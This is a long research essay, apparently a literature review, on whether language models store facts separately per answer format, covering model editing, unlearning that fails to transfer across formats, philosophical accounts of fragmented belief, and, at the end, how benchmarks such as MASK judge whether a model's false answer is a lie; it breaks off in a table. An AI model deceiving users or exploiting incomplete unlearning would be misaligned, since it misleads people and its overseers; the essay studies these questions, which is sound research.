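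Changing the order of training could also help separate storage from access. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, the model practiced the formats before or while it learned the facts, so the practice could have changed where it stored them. Suppose the statement-only version practiced lists of *other* countries only after it had learned the new capitals. If the list prompt then retrieved those capitals, the practice must have made the stored facts accessible, because it didn't include the new capitals and so couldn't have created a second copy of them.

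## If a fact is changed in one format, does it change in the others?

If France moved its government to Lyon, an engineer would like to teach a model the new capital through one kind of prompt and have its answers to other kinds change too. Under the joint-change standard, this is the test of shared knowledge. Scoring it only requires comparing the model's answers before and after the change, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher changes the fact.

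### Three ways to change a fact

Model editing is the most targeted way to change a fact in a language model. Two well-known methods are ROME, which changes the weights of a single MLP layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes both as locating a fact and then changing the weights there.

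Let $k$ be the list of neuron activities in one MLP layer at the last token of "France", and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' vectors, so that the layer adds $Wk$ to the hidden state. ROME searches for a vector $v$ that would make the model continue "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" if the layer added $v$ instead. It then changes the weights so that the layer does add $v$. Without a correction that ROME makes for how common different patterns of activity are, the new weights are

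$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The same change affects every other prompt to some extent. If a prompt produces activities $q$, the layer's output shifts by $(v - Wk)$ times $\frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}$, which is the cosine between $k$ and $q$ if they have the same length. Suppose "France" in a true/false check produces a pattern with a cosine of 0.8 to the original, and "Italy" produces one with a cosine of 0.3. The true/false check then gets 80% of the change meant for France, and Italy gets 30% of it. So an edit carries over to other formats and damages other facts for the same reason, which is that their patterns overlap with the original.

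The formula also shows that this kind of edit can't affect some questions. For example, "Which country has Lyon as its capital?" doesn't contain "France", so the edited pattern is absent while the model reads it.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the new fact. This training can change any of the model's weights, or only those in a few chosen layers. Unlearning is meant to remove a fact without replacing it, for example by training the model to reply "I don't know" or by lowering the probability of text that contains the fact.

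### Measuring transfer

Suppose a researcher changes facts through format A and tests them in format B. Transfer can then be defined as

$$T_{A \to B} = P(\text{changed in } B \mid \text{changed in } A) - P(\text{changed in } B \mid \text{not edited})$$

After an edit, a fact counts as changed if the model gives the new answer. The second term comes from control facts, which the researcher doesn't edit but gives invented new answers so that they can be scored the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 edits succeed as open questions, and the model picks the new answer in multiple choice for 36 of those 90, or 40%. If the editing has damaged the model so badly that it often guesses, it might also pick the invented answer for 20% of the control facts. Transfer is then 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. In a true/false check, a fact should count as changed only if the model accepts the new answer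 *and* rejects the old one.

Transfer needs to be tested in both directions, because even a single store may produce it in only one. In the two-threshold model, an edit made through the open question has to raise the strength of "Lyon" above 2, which is also enough to change the multiple-choice answer. An edit made through multiple choice may raise it only just above 1, which leaves the open answer unchanged. If there were two separate stores, edits would not transfer in either direction.

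None of the experiments below edits a fact through multiple choice and then tests it with the open question, so they cover only half of this comparison. They also don't report $T$, though some results put limits on its first term.

### From one wording to another

An early study by Gupta and colleagues drew attention to the problem by testing whether facts edited as questions also changed in completions. They edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two base models that are now very old, using questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" They then tested the successful edits with prompts such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". The models failed to produce the new answer for about 70% of those edits.

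Edits also fail to carry over between two wordings of the same question, so this need not mean that the model has one store for questions and another for completions. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B realistic updates, such as a company's new head, and tested each with the original question, a rephrased one, and questions that need the new fact as one step. The model answered without reasoning first.

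| Editor | Original question | Rephrased | As one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 37.7% | 3.0% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 63.2% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions | 100% | 100% | 86.5% |

AlphaEdit is a later editor that restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge. At most 42% of ROME's successful edits survived rephrasing, and that assumes every success on a rephrased question was also a success on the original. So at least 58% were lost within a single format, compared with Gupta and colleagues' 70% between two formats. The models and facts differ, so we can't simply subtract one number from the other, but much of the apparent effect of changing format could come from the change in wording. Few people would take the table as evidence that Qwen3-32B stores a fact separately for each paraphrase.

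### True/false checks and multiple choice

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested more formats with a benchmark called HalluEditBench. They collected questions that each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered wrongly, and used seven editors to correct about 2,000 errors per model. Llama3-8B, for example, gave Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. After correcting this to El Cerro del Aripo, they asked the same thing in five other ways:

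- **Rephrased:** What is the name of the highest peak?
- **Yes:** Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point?
- **No:** Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point?
- **Multiple choice:** four mountains, including both of these.
- **Reversed:** Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?

Before any editing, accuracy was zero by construction on the original questions but above zero on all five other question types. Some of those correct answers were guesses, and some may have come from knowledge that the model had but didn't use when Huang and colleagues asked the original questions. Either way, an answer that is right after the edit may have been right before it, so a transfer score also needs the answers from before the edit.

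Six of the seven editors lowered the average over the five types or raised it only slightly. The seventh, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, raised it more. The models could therefore do better on these questions when given the fact, so the difficulty of the formats can't explain all of the poor transfer.

GRACE had the most uneven results. It scored best on the original questions, but on every other type it left the models worse than before the edit. GRACE also leaves the original weights unchanged. It stores the hidden state produced by the edited question, together with a replacement, and substitutes the replacement when a new prompt produces a similar state. Yes/no questions about the same mountain may produce states similar enough to trigger the replacement, which then pushes the model toward "El Cerro del Aripo" when the right answer is "Yes". The replacement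 would then be carrying a finished answer, the same problem that spoils interchange tests.

Newer editors do better. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B one fact at a time, with each edit written as a completion. After the last edit, they tested the model with completions, questions and multiple choice. The four multiple-choice options were the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and an expression of uncertainty. Their editor, GLIME, mixes the edits with training on ordinary conversations and repeats some earlier edits.

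| Editor | Completion | Question | Multiple choice | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 19.3% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 12.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 43.4% | 20.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 37.9% |

Locality measures how well an edit preserves the model's answers to unrelated questions. It is low throughout, so all three editors also changed many unrelated answers.

The published averages don't reveal how many facts changed in both formats, but they do set bounds if the columns cover the same facts. For AlphaEdit, between 6% and 72% of the facts that changed as completions also changed in multiple choice. For GLIME the range is 56–76%. These are bounds on the first term of $T$ only, and with this much damage the second term could matter. A model that guessed among the four options would pick the new answer 25% of the time. (Damage doesn't have to look like guessing, though.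 WISE's 0.0% is well below chance.)

The difference between the editors matters more for the question of storage than either score does. AlphaEdit and GLIME both started from the same Llama model, with the same facts stored in the same way, so the original storage can't explain why GLIME's edits were more successful in other formats.

### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data stated each fact in ten different wordings and contained no questions. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to produce the answer ("generation") and to judge a proposed one ("verification"), reasoning first in both cases. To offset any tendency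 to agree, they asked each verification question both as "Is the answer correct?" and as "Is the answer incorrect?".

The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. One would expect both results if each fact were stored with a single strength, and generating it required more strength than verifying it.

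Davidson and colleagues then rewrote every training statement with a new answer and continued training. When generating answers, the models switched to the new one and practically stopped giving the old one. But they still accepted the old answer as correct, along with the new one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. Accuracy on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, stayed close to its level before the update, so the models had not simply begun to accept everything.

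By the joint-change standard, generation and verification draw on different knowledge here, but a single store can produce the same pattern. For example, the model might store a link from the disease to each drug, name the drug with the strongest link when asked an open question, and accept any drug whose link is stronger than 2.

| | Link to old drug | Link to new drug | Open question | Accepts old? | Accepts new? |
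|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 | 0 | old drug | yes | no |
| After the update | 3 | 5 | new drug | yes | yes |

Both formats use the same two numbers, which the update changed. But the model answers an open question by comparing the links, and a verification question by checking only one of them. As Davidson and colleagues point out, the training included no statement that the old answer had become false.

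In the medical example, accepting both answers may not be a mistake, because a disease can have two cures. Capitals would make a stricter test, since a country that names a new capital has usually given up the old one. It would also be useful to add statements such as "Hoibalbali no longer cures Blue Striped Axzazari" in one format and see whether verification changes in another.

The models reasoned before they verified, so they could have recalled the new drug, noticed that the proposed drug was different and rejected it. They accepted the old drug anyway, which counts against a simple comparison of links and suggests that seeing its name beside the disease brought back the old association, or that the pairing was familiar enough for them to accept. The malaria questions don't rule out familiarity, since the training never paired Hoibalbali with malaria.

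The same paper looks for traces of this state in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 music chart. When asked whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week, the models wrongly said yes more often if the song had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random top-ten song. The effect was largest for adjacent weeks and faded by five weeks. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a trace left by updating. But last week's chart doesn't become false when the new one comes out, so the models may just be confusing dates.

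### Unlearning a name but not its letter

Unlearning studies try to remove a fact without replacing it, so they measure how much less likely the old answer becomes. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King's birth year. They measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped in three formats.

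| Method | Trained on | Question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | questions with "I don't know" | 58% | 34% | 5% |
| Gradient ascent | running text | not compared here | 49% | 20% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the text less likely. In multiple choice, forgetting can lower the probability of the right letter only to chance. If that probability started at 0.9, complete forgetting would lower it to 0.25, a fall of 72%, which is far larger than the falls of 5% and 20%.

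Refusal training and gradient ascent probably fail for different reasons. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse a kind of question, and a multiple-choice prompt may not look enough like that kind to trigger the refusal. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of writing "1947", but nothing in its training lowers the probability of writing "A". Ye and colleagues conclude that such methods may suppress particular tokens and leave the underlying knowledge in place. A good test in their benchmark keeps the open question but makes the model spell its answer with different tokens. If the model then gives the original answer, the change from open question to multiple choice can't be the reason the answer survived.

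Languages again provide a parallel case. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, with three unlearning methods, unlearning a fact in one language clearly lowers performance in others, often more so when the two languages share a family or a script. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of 174 languages, reports that fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to a fact closed as fully as the one used for unlearning. Both results can hold because a fact can become harder to reach in most languages without becoming as hard to reach as in the language used for unlearning. The second study also reports an asymmetry between learning and unlearning across languages. Adding a fact and removing one may therefore lead to different conclusions about whether two formats share knowledge, even in the same model.

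### When an edit fails to transfer

Suppose an engineer uses sentence completions to edit a model so that it gives Lyon as the capital of France, but the model still picks Paris in multiple choice. The model may have had a second copy of the old fact for multiple choice. Or it may have had only one copy, which the edit left intact while adding a new response that overrides it only in completions.

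GRACE shows that the second explanation is possible, since it covers the old fact and leaves all the original weights unchanged. Refusal training is broadly similar. ROME and ordinary fine-tuning do change the weights, but their objective doesn't require erasing the old fact, only making the new answer more likely than the old one in response to the training prompts.

Relearning can help distinguish the two explanations. The researcher edits a group of facts, retrains the model on the original answers to half of them, and tests it on the other half. If the original answers to the second half return, they were probably still in the weights, and the retraining removed whatever was covering them. The facts must have many possible answers, because otherwise the retrained model could get many of them right by guessing. If the old answers returned in the format used for the edit, that would show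 that the edit had covered the old facts in that format. The edit's failure to transfer to other formats would then not be evidence of a second copy.

### When an edit succeeds everywhere

Successful transfer is just as easy to misread. In the table from Gao and colleagues, fine-tuning on paraphrased questions scored 100% on both the original and the rephrased questions. A model with a separate store for each wording could get the same scores, because training on many wordings could update each store. The same applies to an editor that trains on an open question and a multiple-choice question together. An edit can show whether formats share a store only if it is made through one format.

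Damage to the model can also look like transfer. After the same fine-tuning on a second, counterfactual set of facts, the model again scored 100% on both wordings but answered only 52.7% of questions about neighboring facts correctly. This problem is more serious for unlearning, because a model that can no longer answer anything will appear to have forgotten the target fact in every format. The control term in $T$ is meant to detect this damage.

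A third possibility is that the edit changes a step the model performs in every format before it retrieves the fact. Ye and colleagues propose a method that does this deliberately. It changes how the model recognizes a name, so that "Stephen King" leads to what the model knows about Donald Trump, and they report that the effect carries over well between formats. This is useful for blocking every question about a person. But the effect would carry over even if the model stored separate copies of King's birth year for questions and for multiple choice, because the model would lose access to both at once.

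The same worry applies, less obviously, to ROME. It writes the new capital into the hidden state at "France", where any later component that reads that state can use it. If the model then answers "Lyon" in every format, the formats must share a route from "France" to the answer, but they need not have shared the old fact, which could have been stored in two places later in the model. So whether the old answer disappears is often more informative than whether the new one appears. If an edit to a small group of weights removes "Paris" from the answers in a format the edit wasn't trained on, and other facts survive, then the old fact in that format depended either on those weights or on something the edit now blocks.

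### Does it help to know where the fact is?

All of this would be simpler if researchers could find where a fact is stored and change it there. ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original hidden state at one layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

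In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. Across several editing methods and several versions of the editing problem, the tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success after accounting for the layer edited. The additional share was only 3% even for a version designed to resemble tracing, with the same noise in the input. Editing five layers at once, to match the number of states that tracing restores, made little difference.

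An edit that writes "Lyon" into the hidden state can work at many layers, as long as later components use it, regardless of where "Paris" came from. So a successful edit at some layer isn't evidence that the layer stored the old fact. A result on the shared-parts standard may therefore be a poor guide to whether a fact changes in both formats, because an edit made through one format can leave the other unchanged even when both depend on the same components.

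In the later paper *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that editing where tracing points is often no better than editing the whole model. They suggest this is partly because methods that track only the final output tend to pick out components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. They instead looked for the lookup stage, where MLP layers add information about a subject to its hidden state. For a set of athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

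Guo and colleagues then taught three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, using the prompt "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". They fine-tuned the lookup layers, the components found by tracing, or the whole model, with a penalty to protect other facts. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, with football, baseball, basketball and golf as the options. Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple choice and were the most resistant to relearning. The other edits had changed the extraction components more than the lookup layers. Edits to randomly chosen MLP layers did worse than edits to the lookup layers, so leaving the attention heads alone doesn't fully explain the advantage.

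This is probably the best evidence from the editing results that two formats share some internal knowledge. If the models had kept a separate copy of each athlete's sport for multiple choice, outside the lookup layers, they would probably have kept choosing the old sport there. The result may also explain why so many other edits change answers in only one format, since we wouldn't expect a change to the components that extract an answer for completions to affect the ones that extract it for multiple choice.

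A relearning test on athletes can't separate memory from guessing very well when there are only three original sports. The lookup layers also supply other information about an athlete, so an edit there could block a second copy of the fact further along in the way described above. The experiment taught the wrong sport through completions and tested it with multiple choice. Nobody seems to have tried the reverse, teaching a model the wrong sport through multiple choice, with changes confined to the same layers, and then asking it to complete the sentence.

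## Does a model whose answers depend on the format have fragmented beliefs?

Suppose an edited model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" but still picks Paris in multiple choice. Asking which city it really believes is the capital assumes there is one answer, and philosophers have doubted that such questions have one answer even when asked about people.

The doubt goes back to David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) and Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984). Elga and Rayo adapt a case from Lewis in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). Whenever Andy walks to Leicester Square in London, he treats Charing Cross Road as running east–west, but whenever he takes the train there, he treats it as running north–south. No single belief about the road predicts his behavior on both trips. On a fragmentation account, he uses one body of information on foot and another by train,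 and never puts the two together.

Stalnaker used fragmentation to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe. If all of a person's beliefs formed one picture of the world, anyone who believed P and "if P then Q" would automatically believe Q. Someone with several belief states can hold P in one and "if P then Q" in another without ever inferring Q. Fragmentation may not be a defect. Egan suggested in 2008 that creatures like us might need it, because our senses produce beliefs immediately and are sometimes wrong.

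Elga and Rayo also discuss a word puzzle that comes close to a difference in answer format. Many people who can spell "dreamt" struggle when asked whether any English word ends in "mt", but would immediately accept that "dreamt" does. They fail the open question and pass the true/false check without having learned a new word in between.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo describe agents like these with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition (a situation that calls for some information) with the information the agent can use immediately in that situation. For example, Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when he hears her name, but he can't produce her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. His table therefore lists the fact in the row for her name but not in the row for her apartment number.

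Here is an access table for an imaginary model, with one fact and three formats.

| Elicitation condition | What the model does | Information accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Answers "Paris" | Paris is the capital of France |
| Multiple choice | Picks the first option, whatever it is | Nothing about the capital |
| True/false check | Accepts Lyon and rejects Paris | Lyon is the capital of France |

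In multiple choice, the model resembles Jack, who lacks access to something he knows. In the true/false check, it has contrary information, like the witness in another of Elga and Rayo's examples. This witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of lineups, but helps a police artist draw a fat face without a beard. "Confused about the beard" would describe a witness with the opposite pattern equally well, so you would need the table to distinguish them. Similarly, "inconsistent about the capital of France" would describe both the model above and one that answers "Lyon" to the open question but accepts Paris in the check.

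Filling in a row of the table takes several prompts. A model that answers "False" to every statement will reject the true one about Paris, but it has no accessible information about the capital in that format. The table also distinguishes fragmentation from ordinary uncertainty. One model might name Paris half the time in every format, and another might always name it in one format and never in another. Averaged across formats, both name Paris equally often, but only the second is fragmented. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents both kinds of agent by giving each condition its own full set of probabilities.

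The hardest part is deciding how many rows to use. With a row for every possible prompt, the table would just list the model's answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo want enough rows to account for as much of the agent's behavior as possible, but few enough to describe that behavior systematically.

By this test, answer formats may be the wrong rows for the table. Jang and colleagues compared sixteen ways of requesting a fact that the model had learned as a statement. Success depended on how much of the statement's wording came just before the answer. The model retrieved 2% of the facts with one of the statement's final words in place, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request didn't change which requests worked. A table with rows for different request endings would therefore predict this model's answers better than one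 with rows for "statement" and "list".

### One store, three verdicts

The version of that model that practiced only on statements gives the right capital after "The capital of X is" but not after "- Capital of X:". An intervention that contains no information about capitals makes the second prompt work too. If the model stores each capital once, whether its beliefs are fragmented depends on what a belief is, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that there is no universally accepted theory of belief.

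On the access view, fragmentation concerns which information an agent can use in which circumstances. The two prompts make different information available, so the model counts as fragmented regardless of how many sets of neurons hold the capital. Elga and Rayo say that the rows of an access table needn't correspond to separate parts of a mind. They borrow Parikh's analogy of a book buyer who cares only about fast delivery, not whether the seller keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it on demand. The best argument for the access view is that it lets us compare agents that work in completely different ways. For example, a person and a transformer could have the same access table for the capital of France.

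This neutrality is also the view's main weakness. Two models can have identical tables now even if one has a single store that lists can't reach and the other has a second, empty store for lists. They might respond very differently to practice or to an edit. The access view also makes fragmentation very common, since everyone has had trouble recalling a name. Elga and Rayo use the same tables for Jack and the witness, but they list imperfect recall and mental fragmentation as different conditions. If we reserve "fragmented" for cases of contrary information, the model that fails on lists is forgetful rather than fragmented. The philosopher Schwarz accepts that some failures of reasoning, such as overlooking an easy checkmate, are failures of access rather than of knowledge, but still calls fragmentation models a crude simplification.

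On the stored-representation view, a belief is an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, and plays the right part in producing behavior. On this view, the model has one belief about each capital but sometimes fails to retrieve it. This matches what we would say about Jack, who mutters "I know this" when he can't come up with the name. It also explains why Jang and colleagues' intervention worked, since it could hardly have made the model produce the right capital if the model hadn't represented it somewhere. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach of this general kind, which explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations.

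It is hard to say which part of a network is the representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for it in a model's activations, which include its hidden states, and distinguish these from the weights. When the list prompt fails, the late hidden states probably don't contain the capital. If beliefs are activations, the model has no belief about the capital at that moment. If beliefs are in the weights, the model has had one since training, but deciding whether it is fragmented requires counting the separate stores of the fact, which has proved difficult.

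A third view, dispositionalism, treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions. These may include dispositions to behave in certain ways, to form other mental states and, on some accounts, to have conscious experiences (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). A model that shows half of the pattern may partly believe that Paris is the capital, or not believe it at all. Elga and Rayo favor something like this account of *belief* and use tables to describe *information*. They reject the simpler principle that an agent believes whatever it can access in at least one condition, which would mean that the imaginary model above believes both that Paris is the capital and that Lyon is. Lewis tentatively accepted a similar principle for knowledge.

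Dispositionalism fits how people ordinarily talk about one another, and it allows for cases between belief and disbelief, but it doesn't settle how much each disposition should count. A model that succeeds with five formats out of six is presumably close to believing the fact, but the sixth might be the one that matters in practice. With a person, we can often give more weight to actions than to words. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this doesn't work for a model that only converses. If such a model asserts two contradictory things, it isn't obvious what evidence could show which one it truly believes.

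All three views assume that the two answers conflict, but sometimes they may be answers to different questions. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes Copilot giving inconsistent answers to the same questions in different languages. When someone points out an inconsistency, according to the paper, a model might stand by both answers because it treats the questions as different, correct itself the same way every time, or correct itself differently from one exchange to the next. At one level of the paper's test, ChatGPT and Claude kept changing how they corrected themselves.

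The same procedure would be useful for answer formats, because a fragmented agent is one that hasn't combined its information. If a model always settles on Paris when it is given its two answers together, it can combine them, and its beliefs are fragmented only when the questions come separately.

### What a belief representation has to do

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that make a model's internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

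| Condition | What it requires | Standard that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What we decode is mostly true for facts the model should know | Common readout |
| Coherence | Rewording a sentence doesn't change what we decode, and negating it reverses it | Common readout, on matched prompts |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Common readout, with a single probe |
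| Use | The model uses the representation, in a role suited to belief, to decide what to write | Interchange |

Coherence is the most relevant to the problem of formats, but it applies only to sentences that can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" should get the same verdict with or without "True or false?" after it. The open question "What is the capital of France?" has no truth value, so comparing it with the statement requires a probe for the answer itself.

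On this account, beliefs don't have to meet the shared-parts standard. Ablation can help show that a model uses a representation, but two answers don't have to come from the same components. A model with two copies of the Paris fact could meet all four conditions, as long as both copies write the same vector and later layers use it. The conditions don't require joint change either. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs should change coherently over time, but decide not to require it yet. However, an edit that leaves a model representing both "Paris is the only capital" and "Lyon is the only capital" as true still makes the model incoherent.

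Fragmentation most directly threatens the uniformity condition. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way, and say that it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They also make uniformity depend on the tools available, so if researchers learned how the direction for truth changes from one kind of sentence to another, a method that followed those changes could count as uniform. This is reasonable, but it brings back the problem with very flexible translations between states, because a method with enough freedom can find uniformity almost anywhere.

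*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested the four conditions with probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. They report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changes behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, which they count as uniformity, but a probe trained on several domains can succeed by adding up directions specific to each. The change in behavior, which is their evidence for use, is harder to explain away, but it doesn't show that a model uses the same representation to answer an open question and a true/false check.

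Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply Elga and Rayo's idea to language models and doubt that probes could ever reveal fragmented beliefs. They argue that if each context can bring out a different belief, we have to observe the model's behavior in many contexts. They add that a probe may not be able to distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which is treating it as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on the practical stakes.

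They are right that a probe trained and tested in one format can't reveal a difference between formats, but neither can behavior in one format. Both methods need more than one context, and a researcher can train a probe in one format and test it in another. Internal methods can also reveal things that behavior alone can't. Jang and colleagues, for example, found that the failing list prompt needed only a trigger to work. The point about acceptance seems more important. A model that agrees with a user's false claim may have accepted it only for the conversation, and Friedman and Duede suggest testing this by varying the evidence and the stakes separately.

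Other recent philosophical work mostly asks whether language models have beliefs at all. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Almost all the theories of belief and desire examined in *AI Wellbeing* suggest that language agents can have both. In technical work, Elhelo and colleagues write that knowledge is "fragmented" across encodings for different tasks, but they use the word to describe parameters, which is not how Elga and Rayo use it.

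### Can one number predict sixteen answers?

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the part of this view about belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and survey experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked sixteen questions, some for a probability, as a number or on a scale, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at certain odds.

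The hypothesis is that one number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. For a yes/no decision $j$,

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is a gradual version of the two-threshold model from the first section. Each question has its own threshold, at $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, but the answers all depend on the same strength, $z$. They can still look contradictory. Suppose $z$ is 0.6 and a question about a bet has $\alpha = -1.4$ and $\beta = 2$, which puts its threshold at about 0.67. The language model will then report a probability of around 60% but take the bet only 36% of the time, even if the odds make the bet worth taking at any probability above a third. Its threshold for betting is wrong, but a single belief can explain both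 answers.

Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ for new cases from the models' answers to the probability questions and used it to predict their decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order and explained 60–90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that, in these tasks, capable models don't have one opinion for probability questions and an unrelated one for decisions.

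Like state-trace analysis, the method counts how many quantities vary, not how many copies of the knowledge exist, so this result isn't evidence of a single store. The models also formed their judgments from a description in the prompt, so these questions mostly test the decision step rather than whether the model can retrieve a fact from its weights. Still, the method would suit stored facts well, with $z$ as the strength of each fact and one curve for each format.

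Smolin and Wilder also ask whose beliefs these are. They let a model reason for a while, then started several separate continuations from the same point and compared the beliefs in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running conversation from those of the underlying model. The distinction matters here because fragmentation requires a single believer. Two conversations in different formats can show that a model is fragmented if the believer is the model with its fixed weights, but if each conversation is a separate believer, they show only that two believers disagree.

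### Verdicts on three cases

The split between formats is clearest in three of the cases so far. In the first, Elhelo and colleagues' masks removed a fact from one format but left it in others. In the second, the list prompt failed after practice on statements. In the third, models trained on a new answer gave it when asked but still accepted the old one in a check. The table applies the four standards to these cases, using only published results.

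| Standard | Format-specific masks | Blocked by request form | Half-updated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | Separate, though without a control for two halves of one format | No test | No test |
| Common readout | No test | No test | No test |
| Interchange | No test | Shared if both prompts name the same country, separate if they don't | No test |
| Joint change | No test | Separate, if learning counts as a change | Separate |

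Eight of the twelve cells are empty. Joint change gives a verdict for blocked facts because the model learned new capitals from statements, and its answers changed after statements but not after the list prompt. Nobody edited those capitals afterward. For half-updated facts, the verdict depends on counting a format as changed only if the model rejects the old answer in that format as well as accepting the new one. If accepting the new answer were enough, both formats would count as changed, and the verdict would be "shared".

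No case has published results under more than two standards, so we can't yet tell how often the standards disagree about real facts. The disagreement between theories of belief is easier to see.

| View | Format-specific masks | Blocked by request form | Half-updated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Not fragmented | Fragmented | Fragmented |
| Stored representation | Several beliefs with the same content, if the masks mark separate stores | One belief and a retrieval fault | Undecided, since one store or two could produce the answers |
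| Dispositions | Full belief | Partial belief | Belief in the new answer, and partial belief in the old one |

The access and stored-representation views lead to opposite conclusions in the first two columns. Elhelo and colleagues used only facts that their models could supply in every format, so every row of the access table contains the same fact, and nothing is fragmented until the researchers switch off part of the model. Their strongest evidence for separate stores therefore comes from models that aren't fragmented in Elga and Rayo's sense. Jang and colleagues' model shows the clearest split in access, but it is also the model for which there is the best evidence that the difference isn't in what it stores.

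A defender of the access view could reply that the masked models are fragmented in a way that hasn't shown up yet. If an engineer corrected the fact through one format only, the rows might no longer match. This is a reasonable extension of the view, because how an agent would respond to new information is also part of its state of mind. It would make joint change a test for the access view, but asking questions would no longer be enough to fill in an access table.

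### When is a false answer dishonest?

To show that a model lied, researchers have to show that it said something it believed was false. They often try to do this by asking the same question in another context. To measure lying, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statement with a belief that stays consistent across several related questions, and it reports that larger models pass these consistency checks more often. The checks are a good precaution, but they don't fully establish that the model believed its statement was false if the related questions are in one format and the suspected lie is in another.

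A false answer contradicts a model's knowledge, in the sense that matters for honesty, only if the model could retrieve that knowledge in the format used. The statement-only model, for example, couldn't retrieve the capital from the list prompt, and no pressure or incentive led it to give a wrong one. Its answer therefore doesn't contradict its knowledge in this sense, though it may seem to.

The resulting error could be large. For example, a test might cover 100 facts, with a user sometimes pushing the model toward a false answer. In the true/false rows, a fact counts as right only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects a false one.

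| Situation | Facts right |
|---|---|
| Open question, no pressure | 90 |
| True/false check, no pressure | 60 |
| True/false check, with pressure | 40 |

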